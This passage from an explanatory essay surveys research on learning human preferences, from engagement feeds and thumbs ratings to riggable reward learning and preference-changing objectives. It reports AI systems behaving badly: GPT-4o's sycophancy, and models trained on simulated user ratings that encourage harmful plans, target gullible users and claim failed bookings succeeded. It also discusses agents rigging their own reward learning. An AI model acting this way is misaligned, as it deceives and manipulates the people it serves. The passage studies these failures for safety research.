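| Reworded the question | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

Displaying the number had a large effect even though nobody told people to use it. Real systems can't display it, because they would need to know the reward function they are trying to learn, but they can train people or reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging largely by regret.

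Training people to use partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training them to use regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the people trained to use regret were tired after learning two games and a more difficult calculation. They reported more trouble focusing, averaging 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.2 for those trained to use partial return. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time.

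Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers. The researchers also discarded the answers of many people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment. The large effects of training are still fairly convincing, but the experiments could easily have missed smaller effects.

Closer agreement with the algorithm's assumption did not always produce a better reward function. Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the assumption much better, but the algorithm learned less from them than from untrained people's answers. Training people to use regret led to better reward functions in the spaceship game, although their answers agreed with regret no more often than before. The researchers think partial return did poorly because comparisons of partial returns can leave parts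 of the reward function undetermined.

People can also learn to give answers they don't believe in. People trained to use partial return averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale of how often they agreed that the path with the higher partial return was better. Those trained to use regret averaged 6.3. Regret is also closer to how people judge without training, so an algorithm that assumes regret would often be a better fix than training people to use partial return.

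Rewording can have unintended effects too. In a version of the van game with tunnels that lead to random places, a path can turn out well by luck. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge each path by how it turned out, including where the van ended up. Instead, the question made people's answers agree significantly more with regret, which measures how good the decisions were regardless of luck.

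These results matter more for an assistant that acts over many steps than for a chatbot trained on single replies, where partial return and regret make essentially the same predictions. If Dana's assistant asks which of two evenings she prefers, she might choose the one she enjoyed more or the one that left her better placed for the morning, so the assistant should specify which it means.

### Clicks compared with what people say they want

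Social media companies have far more data on choices than any experiment, and they use it to decide what people see. An engagement-based feed ranks posts by how likely a person is to click, reply, share or linger, treating these actions as revealed preferences.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people wanted the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for them. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their engagement-based feed. The researchers mixed these with the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed, then asked people whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

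People rated the algorithm's posts very slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and they left people feeling worse about the other side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. An engineer who looked only at time spent would have concluded that people preferred it.

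Milli and colleagues also worked out what people would have seen if the feed had used their answers. From the roughly 20 posts each person had rated, they kept the ten rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but hostility fell mainly because the feed left out posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's answers were therefore also biased, and a feed that followed them might show people more of what they already agree with.

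The effect might be different with more posts to choose from, since the algorithm had already picked about half of these for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side. But breaking ties this way adds a judgement about what is good for people to see, beyond what they asked for.

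More recent research suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about general values such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then compared each person's ranking of the values with a ranking based on the posts in their feed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that they were opposites.

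People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with posts from the accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted from among those posts. Following an account is also a choice, but usually a more deliberate one than reacting to a post.

Likes and reposts also fitted people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the correlations for replies were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). One likely reason is that people often reply to argue. Replies made up only about 7% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If the algorithm shows people more posts that they argue with, they have more occasions to reply, and it learns to show them still more of those posts.

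The researchers did not test whether this loop causes the mismatch. Their data on individual engagement came from 961 actions by 149 people, and in a second study, the algorithm's choices slightly matched Republicans' values. A mismatch with someone's values doesn't prove that they would rather not see a post, since a person who ranks tradition low may still want to read about it. The answers to Milli and colleagues' question about each post are more direct evidence of what people want to see. The research by both groups is still evidence against assuming that every click means someone wants more of the same.

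### Why a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that this problem doesn't depend on greed by imagining a platform whose operators care only about users but can see only what users do. They compare the operators to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

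Their model has two parts, an impulsive self that reacts to whatever comes next and a patient self that thinks ahead. Applied to Dana, it works as follows. While she still wants to play, each round of the game is worth *v* to her, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if she spent it on something else. After each round, there is a probability *q* that her patient self wants another. Once she has had enough, every further round is worth nothing and costs her *W*. But after each round there is a probability *p* that impulse carries her into the next one before she can stop. On average,

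$$\text{rounds played} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, her patient self doesn't open the game at all.

Suppose *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. The game's designers can use *q* to change how long Dana wants to play, or *p* to change how hard it is for her to stop.

| Version of the game | *q* | *p* | Rounds played | Net value to Dana |
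|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More that she wants to play | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Even harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Ten rounds can be worth 10 to her or nothing, but the game logs ten rounds in both cases. If the designers make the game any harder to stop than in the last row, she does best by deleting it. As they made it harder to stop, they would see her playing time rise steadily and then fall to zero. The same effect may explain why some very heavy users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only *p*, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

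Things that are hard to stop are not always bad for people. If the changes that raise *p* also make each round more enjoyable, the net value can rise at first and fall only later. The platform then needs to know when to stop making these changes, and it can't learn that from the amount of time people spend.

A few survey answers can help the platform interpret a large amount of behaviour. If Dana says she wanted to play five rounds and the log records ten, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = 5, so *p* = 5/6. The platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop. The platform could also suggest a break. If many people leave as soon as they see the suggestion, impulse was probably keeping them there.

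Minimising regretted time would still be a poor goal, because someone who never plays regrets no time, even if she would have enjoyed a few rounds. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption in their model, that the patient self's preferences are the person's real ones.

### Approval in the moment

Many chatbots let people rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This rating is a stated preference, but people usually give it before they have had time to find out whether the advice was good.

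In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had not isolated the effect of the ratings, but noted that users' feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

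The warning signs before the release were weak. The model did well in automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

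The trial with users was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and how much people use the model. If training on approval makes a model too agreeable, that fault will tend to look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. The expert testers were a better check because they compared the model's behaviour with a description of how it should behave.

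*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, found a similar pattern in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm someone's belief that others are conspiring against them, declare that their partner is "toxic", or write every message they send to someone they are dating. The most common severe form was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations studied.

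Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment.

When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had acted or made judgements against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people can't mark an answer down for misleading them if they don't know that it did, and those who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings.

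The low ratings partly result from the method, because these conversations were often identified by expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and each rating covered the whole conversation, not just the harmful part. Nobody saw an alternative reply, so the data can't show that people would have liked a more careful answer less. They do show that the risk did not put people off at the time.

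Companies don't usually train a model on raw thumbs ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. For each conversation, they generated 32 replies and had the preference model choose the best from samples of different sizes. The share of disempowering replies among its choices changed little as the samples grew. The preference model didn't share the raw ratings' strong tilt towards such replies, but it didn't correct the problem either. Training directly on approval also risks teaching a model to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

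### What each channel measures well

Choices are the best guide to what a person will choose next in similar conditions. They are also useful for learning preferences that are hard to put into words, such as how much risk someone will accept for a larger prize. A few choices can be enough if the questions are well chosen. Choices are good evidence of what someone wants when that person understands the options and has time to think, but much weaker evidence when the next option appears before the person can stop. A deliberate action, such as following an account, deserves more weight than a reply written in anger.

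Statements are better for learning things that behaviour doesn't show, such as how long someone meant to stay or which posts they would rather not have seen. They are less reliable as complete instructions, because people leave things out and can't easily tell what is missing. A short question about a particular evening or post is easier to answer well than a request to describe one's preferences in general.

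Immediate approval shows whether the person welcomed a reply. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but a thumbs-up is weak evidence about consequences the person hasn't yet seen or noticed. A second rating a day or a week later would catch some of these consequences, but not false beliefs the person still holds.

Dana's assistant could use the log to predict when she will be online, and ask her at breakfast how many rounds she had meant to play. If it told her at midnight that one more match would do no harm, and she gave the message a thumbs-up, the assistant would learn that she liked hearing this. It would have to ask her again the next day to find out whether the advice was good.

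## When a learning AI gains by changing preferences

An assistant that learns from a user's answers can increase its reward by giving her what she wants or by steering her towards something easier to provide. Steering influences her answer, and sometimes the preference behind it, whereas hiding information to learn her preferences leaves them unchanged.

Suppose Dana wants either help enjoying her late games (option A) or help getting to bed (option B), and her assistant assigns each a probability of ½. The assistant is good at finding her matches and fairly bad at getting her to stop, so satisfying A is worth 10, satisfying B is worth 4, and giving the wrong kind of help is worth 0. If the assistant asks a neutral question and Dana answers truthfully, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

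The assistant could also wait until her friends are calling her into a match and ask then, so that she is certain to say A. If it counts whatever she says as what she wants, it expects 10 and would give up as much as 3 to force the answer rather than ask the neutral question. If it treats her preference as fixed before it asked, it learns nothing from a forced answer. It still thinks A and B are equally likely, so the best it can do is help with A and expect ½ × 10 = 5. It would therefore give up as much as 2 to ask the neutral question instead.

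### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines terms for this difference. It describes a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, based on everything an AI has done and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities are beliefs about a fact that the AI's actions can't change. It is riggable if the AI can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

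For Dana's assistant, the process is unriggable if every action *a* satisfies

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, P(R \mid a, o) = P(R)$$

where *o* is her response and *R* is a candidate reward function. The left side is the belief the assistant expects to hold after acting, and the right side is the belief it holds now. The neutral question passes this test. Half the time the probability of A rises to 1 and half the time it falls to 0, so the average is still ½. If the assistant takes answers at face value, forcing her to say A fails, because the average becomes 1. Anyone who updates beliefs consistently passes, since a person who knows which way the evidence will move them should have moved already.

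Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, and being a doctor brings 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

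A learner like this will even give up reward to rig the result. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have earned 1 more under either career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never gives up reward under every candidate reward function at once, and that any riggable learner would do so under some reassignment of its reward functions.

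An agent can manipulate the learning process even if it can't change how likely each reward function is on average. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. The two reward functions are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

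### Aiming at an answer the AI can't affect

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope within the next hour. The agent can write one itself that is easy to maximise. If the engineer instead specifies the function someone would have written if the agent had stayed off, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues show that this counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

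The researchers tested this with simple agents on a small grid that contained two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced an agent's reward by 0.1. The money was worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. An ordinary agent treated the two careers as equally likely until it met a parent, then adopted that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent pursued whichever career the mother would name by default, and the researchers scored both agents by that career.

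| What the agent knows | Ordinary agent | Its score | Counterfactual agent | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Nothing about their answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

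When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking a question it could have answered itself. It expected 4.9, by its own measure, for taking the money because it still counted banking as half right.

The counterfactual agent did better partly because the researchers had defined the mother's answer as correct and built the agent to aim at it. In practice, a designer would have to choose the default and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection means giving up later corrections. An assistant that aimed at what Dana would have said if nobody had installed it would gain nothing by pressuring her. But it would also ignore any preference she formed, even for good reasons, after she started using it.

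### Do assistance games have this flaw?

Before that work, Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), are open to manipulation. According to Armstrong, their model of the human is so loosely specified that an AI could get a person to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

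Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. In an assistance game, what the person wants is settled before the AI acts. The AI can change what the person says, but it learns nothing from an answer it knows it caused. The assistant that expects only 5 from forcing Dana to say A is in this position.

Christiano added that the problem doesn't return when the AI's model of the person is wrong. An AI that fails to notice that its actions affect what people say may draw false conclusions from their words, but it won't choose those actions to get people to say those things. Taylor gave an example in which an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, and that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, so giving it is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on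 average. The AI expects to learn just as much without giving the person heroin, so it has no reason to give it.

Armstrong replied that the right kind of model is hard to build and that most proposals for learning values lack one. It is also not enough for the AI's beliefs to stay the same on average. Armstrong cites an example of Taylor's in which an AI forces a person to answer at random. If Dana's assistant made her toss a coin and treated the result as her true preference, it would expect 7, the same as if it had asked her what she wanted. But the coin would match her preference only half the time, so the assistant's help would be worth 3.5 on average.

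In a later exchange under Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Rohin Shah argued that rigging requires a system with two parts. An estimator infers what the person wants using a fixed rule, and an actor with a better model of the world earns a reward set by the estimator's output. The actor can then learn which actions mislead the estimator. An assistance game has no such split, because the same beliefs guide both the inference and the action. An AI with a bad model might still give someone heroin to see if they like it, wrongly conclude that they love it, and supply more, but according to Shah it would not have given the first dose in order to reach that conclusion.

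This is a good defence of the mathematical model, but it covers few of the systems companies train. In RLHF, a reward model or a rater estimates what people want and the language model acts, so the split Shah describes is built in.

### The heroin example

Armstrong's *Heroin model* is an attempt to show that treating preferences as fixed isn't enough. In it, an AI can either force heroin on someone or leave them alone. It then observes whether the person seeks out or avoids heroin, and how strongly. The AI assumes that people are perfectly rational and that their preferences never change, but allows those preferences to depend on circumstances, such as strongly wanting heroin if someone has forced it on you and mildly wanting to avoid it otherwise.

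At first, the AI thinks the person very probably just dislikes heroin, so it leaves them alone. Then it learns that a person who has received heroin will desperately seek more, while a person who hasn't will moderately avoid it. If people are perfectly rational, only a preference that depends on whether they have received heroin fits both reactions. In *Heroin model*, satisfying a strong preference is worth 2 and satisfying a mild one is worth 1, so the AI now forces heroin on the person.

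The AI does not expect its actions to change its beliefs, so it passes the test for rigging. According to its beliefs, it is satisfying a preference the person always had. Armstrong points out that better predictions of human behaviour made this AI behave worse. He adds that no observation could correct it, because a complicated enough preference can make any behaviour look rational.

Taylor found a gap in the argument. If we change the reward function that the AI inferred by subtracting 1,000 from every outcome in which someone has forced heroin on the person, it still predicts exactly the same behaviour, because the person never chose whether to receive the first dose. The craving shows that an addict prefers more heroin to none, but not that they are better off than if they had never had any. Taylor also doubts that the example shows an AI making preferences easier to satisfy, since an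 addict might demand twice as much heroin as the AI can provide.

Armstrong accepted that the AI needs some way to put the two situations on a common scale. Taylor's objection therefore shows that the outcome depends on the AI's starting assumptions, which is little help to whoever has to choose them. Taylor makes a more useful suggestion, that the AI look at whether people try to bring the situation about or prevent it. At breakfast, when Dana sets a limit on the game, she is choosing what will influence her at eleven, before that influence begins.

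### When preferences really do change

The defence of assistance games relies on preferences staying fixed. Shah acknowledged that, in the model, a person can't dislike heroin at the start of an episode and want it later in it, and that if this happens in reality, the AI's policy won't be optimal.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how an AI can gain by changing a person's preferences. In the model, the person's reward function at each moment depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Before he believes, he would score the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he would score each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores he gives at the time breaks even after two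 exposures and comes out ahead after three, so over any longer period it does best by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system. The table applies them to Dana.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Dana's at each moment | Changing her can pay off, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Dana's at the end | The AI can ignore every objection she had along the way |
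| Initial reward | Dana's at the start | The AI holds her to old wishes, even if she has changed her mind for good reasons |
| Natural shifts reward | Dana's as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her become wiser than that, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Dana's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her preferences develop | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
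| Myopic reward | Dana's now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use tricks that work at once |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every Dana the AI could bring about | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Systems that recommend posts or videos come closest to real-time reward when they maximise engagement over time. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for language models to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

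An AI can be led to change a person's wishes even when it relies only on the original ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet. If his assistant pushes him into becoming one, he will come to hate the life and rate every step he spends in it at −10. An assistant that counts only his original ambition will push him anyway and keep him there.

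Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only one or two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but one that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that an AI maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will change someone if doing so leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

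Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (the UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"). It allows an AI to influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on under all of those reward functions. An alarm on the morning of an exam might satisfy every version of Dana, but a hard stop at eleven would not, because the Dana who is in the middle of a match objects. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

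Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either allow only influence that nobody would object to, which often results in a system that does nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. More data would not remove this trade-off, because the analysis already assumes that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change. The same mathematical structure can describe both harmful and welcome influence. If Bob's story were about therapy that he dreads and later values, many people would want the AI to go ahead.

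In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, and that systems will influence people whatever their designers intend. They propose that an AI should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being within certain limits. One is on how much conflict it may cause between the person's urges, goals, identity and values. Another is on how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back. Someone would have to set each limit. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, with no experiments. The limit on dissatisfaction also depends on the preferences the person has at the end, so an assistant that had thoroughly changed Dana could still meet it. The other limits would have to prevent such a change.

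*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population. It studies how closely an AI should follow people's current values when those values are changing and people influence one another.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if training rewarded it for getting their approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations as those users would. The researchers then trained the model towards well-rated replies and away from badly rated ones. They used about 128,000 opening situations of 28 types, in four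 settings.

In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or violence and gave good ratings to replies that supported it, so the model learned to encourage them. In the booking setting, the tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked political questions, the model enthusiastically agreed with them, however extreme their views.

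The advice setting comes closest to steering Dana towards an easier answer. Users were unsure whether to try a harmful activity, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful activity. Williams and colleagues say this setup is unrealistic, but think a model could learn to pick out the people who would respond this way.

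They tested that possibility in the therapy setting by making only some of the users easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The results were similar when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this kind of training.

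Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were poor at detecting the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were indistinguishable. When the researchers let one model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that it had worked. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This discarded a large share of the conversations but often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage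 people from making them, which is harder to notice.

Because all the users were simulated and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, the experiments show what this kind of training rewards, but not how easily a model could change what real people want. The closest evidence from real users comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. They also found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one conversation in 300. That is rarer than the 2% of users in the experiment, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting would stop if the share were smaller. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings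 had changed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that RLHF may reward models for manipulating users. It cites studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive.

### Asking people after they know the outcome

One remedy that researchers have tested with people is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution but have to rely on the chatbot to find out which ones have it. A model trained on ratings given straight after the conversation learned to claim falsely that products met the shopper's needs. Its ratings rose, but shoppers made worse purchases.

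In the alternative method, a language model simulates what the shopper would buy and how the purchase would turn out, and the rater sees the result before scoring the chatbot. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't raise its score by creating false hopes, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

Liang and colleagues trained one model in each way, using simulated raters, and then recruited 200 people to shop with one or the other.

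| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled them and one that served them much better. This is strong evidence for asking people again later, at least when the outcome is quick and easy to check. The method requires a model that can simulate outcomes reasonably well, and Liang and colleagues expect the method to need further work where consequences are complicated or slow to appear.

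It also corrects mistaken expectations but not changed preferences. The researchers told each shopper what to look for, and the chatbot could not change those instructions. If Dana's assistant had spent a month making her stop caring about sleep, she would still be satisfied the day after a late night. A record of what she wanted before that month would show that she had changed, but not whether she was right to change.

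## Which preferences count when answers depend on the question

Even an assistant that gains nothing by steering Dana can affect what she says she wants, because people's answers depend on how someone asks. Sometimes the wording distorts a preference she already has. At other times she has no preference until the question prompts her to work one out, and then it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

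### Preferences that people form while answering

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 10% chance of $90, so both pay $9 on average. Many people pick the likely win when choosing between them, but name a higher price for the long shot when asked what they would sell each bet for. Someone might ask $7 for the likely win and $12 for the long shot, which suggests they value the long shot more, yet still choose the likely win. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971, and later found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to show that the effect came from poor incentives or confusion, but it persisted.

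The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount of the prize and don't adjust far enough for the small chance of winning it. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance. An AI system that learned only from prices would conclude that these people like long shots, and one that learned only from choices would conclude the opposite. More answers of the same type would make each system more confident.

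Slovic concluded that people often form a preference when asked, based on whatever the question makes prominent, rather than recalling a ranking they already have. Kanwal and Tran describe similar findings from medicine, where people favour a treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Answering can also have lasting effects, because people often come to value something more after choosing it, mainly when their preference was weak to begin with. But people do have some preferences before anyone asks. Dana, for example, already knows that she would rather sleep in a bed than on the floor.

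Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, observed something similar when people designed their own feeds for Bluesky, a social network. The 400 participants first described the posts they wanted to see. About half then answered questions from GPT-5 about the feed's purpose, topics and qualities such as tone, with suggested answers to choose from. The rest received written advice on what to consider and wrote a second description themselves. Everyone then compared a feed based on their first description with one based on their second attempt.

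| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with GPT-5 | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their first feeds. Some of the interviewer's questions filled a gap. One person had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer found out that this meant northeast Ohio. Other answers are harder to interpret. A fan of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had said nothing about tone. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some excitement, and the fan chose factual and marked it as essential. The fan may always have disliked hype, or may have decided only when asked.

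Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people often construct their preferences during such an interview, and that the suggestions help shape those preferences. People also sometimes answered questions they didn't care much about, and the system could then give those answers too much weight. One person who asked for Star Wars posts both times found more of them in the first feed.

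The interview seems to have improved the feeds, but it may also have changed people's standards. People who had been interviewed rated even the posts from their first feeds lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them think harder about what they wanted. People may also have recognised the feed they had worked harder on and rated it more generously. The whole study took place in one session, so it can't show whether they would have wanted the same feed a week later.

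### Uncovering, forming and imposing a preference

An interface uncovers a preference when the person already had it and would express it in answer to any fair question. Dana already knows she hates abandoning her team mid-match, so she will turn down a hard stop however the assistant words the offer. An interface helps form a preference when it gives someone a reason to want something they had not considered. Dana might never have thought of a warning before the last match, but she might see at once that it would let her finish and still get some sleep. An interface imposes a preference when the answer comes from something the person would not accept as a reason, such as a pre-ticked box.

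One screen can have all of these effects on different people, and their answers will look the same in the log. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They add that user satisfaction doesn't settle the question, because subtle manipulation can also leave people satisfied. The same doubt applies to Kim and colleagues' *Elicitive User Interfaces*, where people mostly picked alternatives the system had suggested.

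An assistant could try several tests. The table shows what one would expect from each.

| Test | Uncovered preference | Newly formed preference | Imposed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in different words, with different defaults | The answer stays the same | The answer may depend on which examples the person saw | The answer follows the default |
| Ask again a week later, with no default | The answer usually stays the same | The answer often stays the same | The answer often changes |
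| Explain how the first question may have affected the answer, and offer a chance to change it | The person keeps the answer | The person usually keeps it and can say why | The person often changes it |

The first test is hard to run on one person, because Dana can see a question for the first time only once. A company can instead show different versions to different users at random. Suppose that 70% choose the hard stop when its box is already ticked, and 40% choose it when the warning's box is ticked. If ticking a box never puts anyone off that option, then 40% would choose the hard stop either way, 30% would choose the warning either way, and 30% would accept whichever option is ticked. These percentages don't tell the company which group Dana is in.

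Stability is also an imperfect sign that a preference is really Dana's. If people come to value what they have chosen, she may defend the hard stop a week later only because she once accepted it. And a preference that was really hers may change when her exams end.

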